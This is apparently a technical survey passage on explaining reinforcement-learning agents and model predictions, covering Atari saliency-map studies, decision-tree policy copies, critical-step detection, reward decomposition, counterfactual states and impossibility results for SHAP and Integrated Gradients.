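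In Pong, just before a strong agent's winning shot, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to its opponent. However, the agent had a memory, and the method blurs only the current image. A low score for the ball may therefore mean only that the agent could already predict the ball's path from memory. In Breakout, the map highlighted part of the wall as the agent dug a tunnel through the bricks, and Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

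In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how common such reasoning was. They searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated salient areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40, the researchers also inferred from the map what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further evidence. One team checked its interpretation against more runs of the game. Another tested two claims by changing the game, for example by adding a pellet beside Pac-Man's usual route. The agent did not eat the pellet and repeated its old moves, which supported the suspicion that it had memorised them.

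Some claims were too vague to test. One paper said that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would disprove this.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game draws each image from an internal record of where everything is. Blurring or masking changes the image but not that record, so the network may receive an image the game could never produce, such as a screen with a smudged ball. Altering only the image also limits what a saliency map can show, because a change in the network's output when pixels change is not evidence that the network represents "the ball" or "a tunnel" as a person would.

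Atrey and colleagues edit the game's internal state and then render the image from it. They recommend stating a claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. A good test changes the game but keeps the concept that the claim is about. For example, if an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, it should also aim at a tunnel in another part of the wall. Moving the agent to a new position is a poor test of many claims because it changes several relevant things at once.

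In Breakout, researchers shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without otherwise changing it. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the saliency pattern either. The tunnel's high saliency therefore depended on its location and was not evidence that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims the ball at the tunnel, but it doesn't rule out aiming, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

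Their next test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, the agent must travel every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies, and the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the agent's own figure. They tried four changes to the displayed score:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

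All four changes to the displayed score reduced the rewards that the agent collected, usually because it died early, but by different amounts. The score therefore affected the agent's behaviour, as the saliency map suggested. But the saliency of the score changed in nearly the same way over time in every condition, so the map gave little indication of how the agent used the score or how much a change to it would reduce the rewards. For object masking, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper calls all but one of them insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

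The last test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the agent. With object masking, the relationship was weak and inconsistent even in ordinary play. With blurring, closer enemies tended to be more salient, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers deliberately moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something other than distance probably produced most of the original pattern, and watching more episodes could not have revealed this.

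Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish them. A later finding about Pong supports this. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that an agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent with a perfect score whose saliency map leads reviewers to think it understands that it should return the ball. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent moved the wrong way and missed.

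### Randomising the network

More basically, a map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

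Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a model. Someone who saw a clear outline of a bird in such a map might well believe that it explained why the network recognised a bird.

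The tests became popular, but later work showed that a method can fail them for other reasons. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so both a trained and a random network may respond to it. They designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes another shape, and different networks had to identify one or the other. Guided Backprop now highlighted the relevant object and passed, but so did plain gradients, so the revised test gave no reason to prefer either method.

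Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test gives excellent scores to methods that produce noise, because two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common. The test can also give a faithful method a low score. If the lower layers of a loan network discarded the postcode, randomising the layers above would not bring it back, so a faithful explanation would give the postcode zero importance both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backprop predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test.

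A method whose maps never change with the network still can't explain what the network learned. The replies show that how much the maps change is a poor way to rank methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the random weights.

Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on four Atari agents with five methods, including LIME, SARFA and the blurring method. Most maps changed substantially, but those from the blurring method depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. This was because the method's formula adds up the changes for all actions. When the researchers measured only the change for the chosen action, the dependence rose sharply. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. LIME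 did badly on one of the three similarity measures, probably because its patches have the same edges whatever the network has learned.

### Uncovering the screen piece by piece

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the most salient pixels affect the agent's output. For 1,000 states of each game, they started with a fully covered screen, uncovered 84 pixels at a time from the most salient down, and recorded the output for the agent's original action. With a good map, the output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve.

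The results depended on what covered the screen. For the Pac-Man agent, the researchers measured how much better the chosen action was than the others. When the cover was black, SARFA scored 1.70 and a random map 0.06. With random colours, SARFA scored −0.74, worse than the random map's −0.22. SARFA had also used black to draw these maps. When it used blurring instead, it scored 1.12 with random colours, but its results with black fell to about the level of a random map. So each map showed the agent's sensitivity to a particular way of hiding parts of the screen, and no method did well in every test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that such tests also depend on the size of the altered patches and on whether one measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

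The best method also depended on what the researchers wanted to explain. SARFA was generally best at finding what made the chosen action better than the others, while covering patches one at a time was better at finding what affected the overall value of the state. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the displayed score, which the other methods regularly marked. A score can indicate how well the game is going without favouring any action. But an auditor who used only SARFA might miss that an agent's behaviour depends on the score, as it did in the Amidar example.

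### Testing maps against behaviour

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these problems by comparing saliency maps between agents. They add up the saliency within each object and average it over a fixed set of screens. A brightly coloured object may have high saliency in any network, but this can't explain a difference between two agents shown the same screens. They then check whether the difference predicts how the agents behave.

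In Breakout, the researchers trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for A2C and PPO. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at points during training, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. These colour tests are much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone, but they show only that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depended on the bricks' colour, not what they used the bricks for.

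Researchers used a version of Pong with two balls to test whether saliency also predicts what an agent will pursue. The colours and movements were the same for all agents, but hitting the second ball earned a reward in one variant and nothing in another. The researchers gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more saliency, even after the two balls swapped colours. Agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still sometimes pursued it, and their maps had also shown some saliency for it.

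## How can a whole policy or a course of action be explained?

Saliency maps and Shapley values explain an agent's output in one state, but people may also want to know how the agent behaves in general, or which move lost a game. Saulières separates these questions by dividing explanations into those of policies, sequences and single actions. To explain a policy, some methods produce a readable copy of it, and others show selected examples of the agent's behaviour. Researchers have not agreed on a standard classification, but this one is useful because answering one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered.

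### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Saulières counts 34 works that build a surrogate, which is a simpler policy that imitates the original. Half of these works use decision trees, in which each leaf gives an action, so a reader can trace any decision.

The obvious approach is to record the original agent, or expert, and fit a tree to its states and actions, but the tree's mistakes can take it to states that the expert never visited. For example, a delivery robot that always charges early provides no examples of what to do with an almost empty battery. If the tree once fails to charge, it has no examples to follow, and its next mistake may take it even further from the states it was trained on. Suppose the tree makes a mistake in 1% of familiar states, and every action after its first mistake is wrong. Over 100 steps it will make about 37 wrong choices on average, compared with one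 if it could recover immediately.

An algorithm called DAGGER addresses this by running the copy, labelling the states it reaches with the expert's actions, and retraining on all the data so far. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add information about how much each mistake could cost. Their method, VIPER, gives each state the weight

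V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the return the expert expects minus the return after the worst possible action. In the delivery example, the robot with a low battery expects 9 if it charges and 1 if it delivers now, so the weight is 8. If a robot with a full battery can earn 10 immediately, or 9 after an unnecessary visit to the charger, the weight is only 1. VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states. The first round uses the expert and later rounds use the latest tree.
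2. Label each state with the expert's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, picking states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best in test runs.

In Pong, where the highest possible reward is 21, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games each. They compared the smallest trees that reached a given reward:

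| Reward | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

For balancing a pole on a cart, a VIPER tree with three nodes earned the maximum reward of 200. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Nobody could understand a tree of that size as a whole. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could prove safe, and such policies can be more complex than ones meant for people to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that they perform poorly when no tree approximates the expert well.

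A tree can also match the expert's results for different reasons. The Pong network received images, but the tree received only the position and movement of the ball and the player's paddle. If the network followed the opponent's paddle, as some Pong agents do, the tree could not have revealed it.

The copy can also have its own flaws. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree played perfectly in test games. A proof program then found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't fail in that case. The researchers corrected the tree and proved that it would never lose, but the proof doesn't apply to the network.

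Even agreement with the expert can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor with a prize near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end, say 30 and 29.5. The expert walks left and turns down just before the end to collect the larger prize. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. One that always goes right earns 29.5 although it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere, so it is the better policy but a very poor explanation of the expert. Anyone using a surrogate as an explanation therefore needs to check its actions as well as its return.

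### Showing the most important moments

Another way to explain a policy is to show people a few clips of the agent in action. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, chooses states where the choice of action matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of importance as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, this importance equals VIPER's weight. It is therefore 8 for the robot with a low battery and 1 for the robot with a full one, so a one-clip summary would show the robot going to charge.

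As the agent runs, HIGHLIGHTS keeps a summary of a fixed number of states, each with the steps around it. A new state replaces the least important one in the summary if it is more important. Because the most important states are often nearly identical, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary instead. This leaves room for less important states that show something different.

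The formula depends heavily on the worst action, even if the agent would never choose it. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9 and −50. The importance is 60, although the agent would lose only 1 by taking its second choice. If the values were 10, 2 and 2, the importance would be only 8, although the agent would lose 8 by taking anything but its first choice. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey of explainable reinforcement learning, note that such measures tend to pick out extreme situations. These situations are useful for checking an agent in a dangerous job, but they give a poor picture of its routine behaviour.

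Summaries can also make different agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may agree on what to do at the most important moments, such as when they are about to reach the goal, so a viewer would miss the decisions that separate them. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, had a similar problem in a game where the agent must shoot a dragon. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV mostly chose states where the agent should shoot, so they changed it to include a wider range of action values. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes several other selection rules that don't rely on gaps in value. But every summary leaves out most of the agent's behaviour, and the clips show what the agent did without explaining why.

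### Finding the steps that decided a game

HIGHLIGHTS needs the agent's action values and looks for moments that matter in general. To explain the result of one game, we instead want the steps on which its final reward depended. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, look for these steps using only recorded games and their results. They train a model to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions. The model reduces each step t to a number f_t, taking account of similarities between steps and between games, and then predicts

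final reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The weights are the importance scores. In the basic version they are the same for every game, so a large weight marks a time step, such as step 40. To explain a particular game, EDGE adds the steps that are closely related to the important ones according to its model.

A step that predicts the result may not have caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agent lost because it was out of position, but an earlier mistake may have put it there.

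Their main test therefore changes what the agent does. They take the longest unbroken run of steps among those marked as important, replay the game up to that point, and replace the agent's actions during the run with random ones. The agent then finishes the game normally. The score is

log(share of the game replaced) − log(change in reward as a share of the maximum)

Lower scores are better. For example, if randomising 10% of a game changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −1.6. EDGE did better than the alternatives in all three main games.

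In another experiment, Guo and colleagues used EDGE to identify 30 steps that were often important in past games, then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in new games. This lowered its win rate in Pong by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by the other methods. In a game where a runner must get past a blocker, EDGE's advantage was much smaller, with a drop of 35 points compared with 29 to 34 for the other methods.

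Another test of EDGE involved a runner that lost because its opponent deliberately fell over, which somehow made the runner fall too. Hiding the opponent from the runner at the steps that EDGE marked raised the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points. This is good evidence that the opponent's behaviour at those steps contributed to the losses.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. The mask learns to randomise as many steps as it can while keeping the average return as close as possible to the original. A step counts as important if the mask is likely to leave the agent's action unchanged. In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random while the ball is flying away from it, but not when the ball is about to arrive.

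Across ten games, the masked agents' average return differed from that of the original agents by a mean of 5% and a maximum of 15%. StateMask scored best on the test from EDGE in every game. This is expected, because the test randomises actions and StateMask is trained to find the steps where randomising them matters. When the researchers attacked 10% of the steps, the win rate in Pong fell by 85 points with StateMask and 63 with EDGE. In the board game Connect 4, the drops were 35 and 33 points, a difference within the variation between runs.

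Developers can improve an agent by retraining it from the important steps. Using the steps StateMask chose raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games with figures in the main results. *RICE* (2024) simplifies the mask's training by giving the mask a bonus for each step it randomises, and then starts some of the agent's further training from the important states.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can miss important steps whose effects cancel. If random actions lower the return by 5 on average at one step and raise it by 5 at another, the mask can randomise both without changing the average return. The mask can also miss a step when the agent has a backup option. If a robot passes two chargers and needs only one, the mask may keep the robot's own action at one charger and mark the other as unimportant, although they are equally useful. Even a correct list of critical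 steps doesn't show which features of those states led the agent to act as it did.

### Removing experiences and retraining

We can also ask which training experiences led the agent to behave as it does, rather than which steps determined a result. One approach is to remove some recorded sequences, or trajectories, from the training data, train a new policy on the rest, and see what changes. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts this idea to agents that balance two goals, such as a running robot that should be fast but save energy.

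They record 25 runs of the agent for each balance between the goals, cut the runs into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, and group similar pieces. One group might contain long leaps and another short strides. They then train one copy of the agent on all the pieces and further copies that each lack one group. For a group c, the score is

score(c) = |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

where w₁ and w₂ are the importance of each goal, and ΔR₁ and ΔR₂ are the relative losses in return when the group is missing. (The formula in the paper repeats ΔR₁, apparently by mistake.) Suppose that the goals are equally important. If removing the leaps lowers the return for speed by 20% and raises the return for energy by 10%, the score is |0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1| = 0.15. If both returns fall by 20%, the score is 0. Rajapakse and colleagues prefer this measure because a drop in both returns may only mean that the copy had too little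 good data.

However, TREX removes recordings of the finished agent, not the experiences the agent learned from. It shows which recordings a copy needs to reproduce the behaviour, and the original agent may have needed something different. The copies are also surrogates, so they may behave like the agent for different reasons. The method has to train a new policy for every group of recordings, and a person has to watch each group and decide what its recordings have in common before naming it.

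### Splitting the reward into parts

To explain a single action, reward decomposition divides the reward into named parts and learns a separate action value for each:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the delivery robot's reward of 1 for delivering immediately is 4 for the parcel minus 3 for having to fetch the stranded robot. The reward of 10 for a full load is 12 for the parcels minus 2 for electricity. The full load comes one step later, so we multiply its parts by the discount factor of 0.9.

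| Action | Parcels | Rescue | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge first | 10.8 | 0 | −1.8 | 9 |
| Deliver now | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage of charging | 6.8 | 3 | −1.8 | 8 |

The robot charges mainly because it can then deliver more parcels. It also charges to avoid needing a rescue, although the electricity bill counts against charging. An attribution to the battery reading leaves out these reasons.

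The explanation depends on how the designer divided the reward. If the designer had counted the rescue as part of delivery, the table would have two columns, and the deliveries column would contain the whole advantage apart from electricity, 9.8, although the robot would behave the same way. If the only reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, there may be no natural way to divide it. The values are also the agent's estimates of future rewards, which can be wrong, and they don't show which features of the state produced them.

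Most post hoc methods work on any trained agent, but reward decomposition usually has to be planned in advance. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that developers have to design both the agent and the reward function for it. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers one version that uses given reward parts and another that learns them. The second version does not need the reward to be divided beforehand, but a person has to work out what each learned part means. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines reward decomposition with HIGHLIGHTS, so people can see both what the agent does at important moments and which rewards it expects.

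### Tracing an action to its consequences

A causal model of the environment can show the steps between an action and its reward. For the delivery robot, a simple model would have arrows from charging to the battery level, from the battery level to the number of parcels delivered, and from there to the reward. We could then explain that the robot charges because a full battery lets it deliver a full load. To explain why the robot didn't deliver immediately, we would set the action to "deliver" and follow the arrows to the reward.

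Someone has to supply the variables for such a model, and usually the arrows between them. The model also describes how the world responds to the robot, not how the policy chose the action, so, like SVERL, it can't show whether the policy planned the action or memorised it.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, use an agent that learns a model of how its environment changes. When the user expected a different action, this model predicts what would have happened after it. A second model, trained on the same experiences in reverse order, then works back from that result to an earlier state in which the agent would have taken the expected action. The user sees this state as a picture and can compare it with the real one. If the picture shows a cow where the real scene has none, the missing cow may be why the agent didn't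 fetch milk.

The reverse model learns to reproduce the states that came before an action in the agent's experience. Its training doesn't include a test of whether the policy would choose that action when given the generated picture, so a user should run the policy on the picture before relying on the explanation.

### States in which the agent would act differently

For an agent, the equivalent of a counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual state, which is a state changed so that the agent would choose another action. For example, suppose Pac-Man takes a detour to a pellet when a ghost is present. If he would go straight to the pellet without the ghost, the ghost explains the detour better than a failure to recognise the shortest path does.

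For agents that receive images, Huber and colleagues treat the search as a translation problem, like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. They sort game screens by the action the agent chooses and train a network, the generator, to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. They train a second network to tell real screens from generated ones and to recognise which action each screen belongs to. The generator must also turn its result back into the original screen, which discourages unnecessary changes.

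The agent chose the intended action in 46% to 70% of the generated screens, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the only earlier method. The remaining screens were not valid counterfactuals, and running the agent on each screen would identify them. But the agents normally receive four successive frames, from which they can detect movement, while the method generates only one. Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of that frame, as if nothing in the game were moving. The agent might act differently on the same screen during normal play.

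A small change to a screen may also be hard or impossible to bring about in the game. RACCER, the method by Gajcin and Dusparic, therefore looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose the desired action. It prefers sequences with low values on three measures:

- **Reachability:** the number of actions in the sequence.
- **Fidelity:** 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions.
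- **Uncertainty:** 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the desired action at the end, given that the environment may change in the meantime.

If the agent would take the two actions in a sequence with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the second measure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Gajcin and Dusparic include it because some reachable states are misleading. Suppose an agent can open a door with a red or a blue key but strongly prefers the blue one. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is true but gives the wrong idea of how the agent normally gets there.

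RACCER computes a weighted sum of the three measures and searches a tree of possible actions for the lowest total. In the dragon game, all of its counterfactual states were possible under the rules and led to the desired action. For GANterfactual-RL, 76% were possible and 58% led to the desired action. RACCER's states are all possible because it searches within the game, and they all lead to the desired action because it discards any that don't. However, RACCER found an answer in only 75% of cases, while GANterfactual-RL always produced one. In about two-thirds of the cases without an answer, a well-trained agent would never have taken the desired action. For a poorly trained agent on another task, crossing a frozen lake, RACCER found an answer in only 44% of cases.

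A reachable state is more useful to someone who wants the agent to behave differently, but it can make it harder to tell why the agent made its original choice. On the way there, the agent may have moved, cut down a tree and given another tree time to grow back. Any of these changes could be the reason for its new choice. To find out which one matters, we would have to undo them one at a time and rerun the policy, even if some of the resulting states could never arise in the game.

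## What can be inferred about a model from its explanation?

Someone who receives an explanation often wants to know how the model would treat a different input. The approved loan applicant scores 1.0, with SHAP values of 0.30 for income and 0.20 for home ownership. The bank would not have approved the same person as a renter, because its formula gives a high-income renter 0.5. If the formula were instead 0.6 × income + 0.4 × home, the applicant's score of 1.0, the average score of 0.5 and both SHAP values would be unchanged, but a high-income renter would score 0.6 and be approved. The SHAP values are correct for both formulas, so they can't be used to determine whether the bank would approve the renter.

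### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

The same problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

They wanted to fix a weakness of plain gradients. Consider a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation gives x no credit, although the output is higher than it would be at x = 0. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

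IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero credit, so black pixels get none with this baseline.

The loan formula also works for fractions, so we can apply Integrated Gradients to it, with the low-income renter as the baseline. The slope for income is 0.3 + 0.4H, and H goes from 0 to 1 along the line, so the average slope is 0.5. The average slope for home is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. SHAP gives the same shares when it compares these two applicants. If the bank stored its scores in a decision tree, Integrated Gradients would give every feature a share of zero, because a tree's output is flat except at its cut-offs.

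Completeness means that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), or to f(x) minus the average output if there are many background rows. It is the same as SHAP's efficiency axiom. Integrated Gradients satisfies it if the model is smooth enough. Linearity, in the form needed here, requires that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

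More than one method has these properties. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line used by Integrated Gradients is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Averaging over several paths can also do this, and Shapley's rule averages over paths that change one feature at a time. The two methods can give different answers. If the model returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), and the baseline is (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley's rule gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

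According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the sign and size of an attribution their meaning. An attribution is a feature's share of the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, not the effect of changing the feature slightly from its current value.

### Opposite behaviour with the same attribution

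Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how little one reveals about the other. Pick an input x, one of its features and a range around that feature's current value. Then pick any two ways in which the output might respond within the range, such as rising and falling. Let F₀ be all the models that respond in the first way and F₁ all those that respond in the second. A user looks at the attribution and decides which group the model belongs to, choosing F₁ with probability h(attribution). Two numbers measure how well this works:

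specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(attribution) over models in F₀
sensitivity = lowest value of h(attribution) over models in F₁

The theorem is that, for every complete and linear method and every decision rule h,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, with 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof uses models that depend only on the feature in question. Completeness and linearity make that feature's attribution equal to f(x) minus the average output over the background data. We can give the model any curve near x and a straight line farther away. Changing the line's slope moves the average up or down by any amount, so the attribution can take any value. A model that rises near x can then have the same attribution as one that falls there. A user who answers "falling" with probability h when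 given this attribution is right with probability h for the falling model and 1 − h for the rising one.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary around x and that some background data lie outside the range being studied. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include the ones in the proof. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't cover someone who already knows that the model is, say, a short formula.

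Even very simple models can mislead, though. Take f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with background data spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. The average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 0.75, so

attribution = (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1
slope at x = 1: 2a − 1

For a = 1 the attribution is −0.75 and the slope is +1. The negative attribution is correct, because the output of 0 is below the average of 0.75, but raising x slightly would raise the output. The two signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens with probability of about 0.31 if a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.5 for a family of such curves. Their proof also needs the background data to average zero, but they omit this condition from the statement of the result.

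At a = 4 the attribution is exactly zero, but the slope is 7. People do read a zero attribution as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

### Tests on trained networks

The models in the proof might never arise from real training, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five datasets of tables and three of images, trained ten networks on each, and explained 20 test inputs per network. For each feature they moved its value up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could answer two questions:

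- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does?
- Is the output unusually sensitive to the feature?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On some of the tabular datasets, plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and LIME did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, which makes the gradient at one point a better guide to how the model behaves nearby.

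The version of LIME in this test adds a little random noise to the input and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The standard LIME software for tables compares whole ranges of values, so it might not have the same advantage. The image test also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because the software hid groups of pixels while the questions were about single pixels.

Some of the failures on the first question arose because the test treated a higher attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help, without checking whether the feature was above or below its average. This inference can fail even for a linear model. In the loan model, income has a SHAP value of −0.30 for the low-income homeowner, yet a higher income would raise the score. A baseline at each feature's lowest value avoids this problem because every input then lies at or above the baseline. Integrated Gradients generally did better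 with that baseline than with one at the average. The experiments are therefore good evidence against inferring advice directly from the sign of an attribution, as some published work does, but weaker evidence that no better interpretation would have worked on these networks.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone with access to the model can run an altered input instead of using an attribution. For example, one run with the applicant listed as a renter shows that the bank would have refused them.

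Answering a question about a range of values requires more runs and some limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we increase the feature by up to 0.05. We want to distinguish a model whose output never rises above its starting value from one whose output rises at least 0.01 above it somewhere in that range. Three evenly spaced runs are enough to be certain, because every point in the range is less than 0.01 from one of them.

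Bilodeau and colleagues analyse runs at random points instead. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, n random runs over a range of width δ detect a rise of ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect the rise more than 90% of the time. This is too few if the output peaks at a corner of the region, where only half as much of each feature's range is close enough to count. The same calculation then gives about 22 million. A regular grid with three values per feature needs 59,049 runs and leaves no doubt. Either way, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

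Querying the model directly works better here than using attributions because it addresses the exact question. But a refused applicant usually can't run the bank's model and may have only the explanation.

### When an explanation rules something out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study this position. The recipient starts with some background knowledge, which is a set F of functions that the model might be. The prediction narrows F to F_predict, the functions that give this output for this input. The explanation narrows it again to F_explain, the functions that also have this explanation. Now draw a random sample S of n other inputs. The explanation is informative if

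P(F_explain allows fewer patterns of outputs on S than F_predict) > 0

There must be some chance that the explanation rules out a set of predictions that the recipient had considered possible. The theorems assume that the explanation is computed exactly.

Suppose a loan applicant knows the background data and knows that only income and home ownership count. Given only the applicant's score of 1.0, every other applicant could also score 1.0, but the SHAP values rule this out. They imply that the scores of the other three kinds of applicant add up to 1, and that a high-income renter scores 0.2 more than a low-income homeowner. The explanation is therefore informative, although the high-income renter's score could still be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 if scores run from 0 to 1. Günther and colleagues accept that an informative explanation isn't necessarily useful, and regard being informative as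 a minimum requirement.

Many explanations fail even this requirement when features are continuous and the recipient knows little about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | a function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
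| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | – | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

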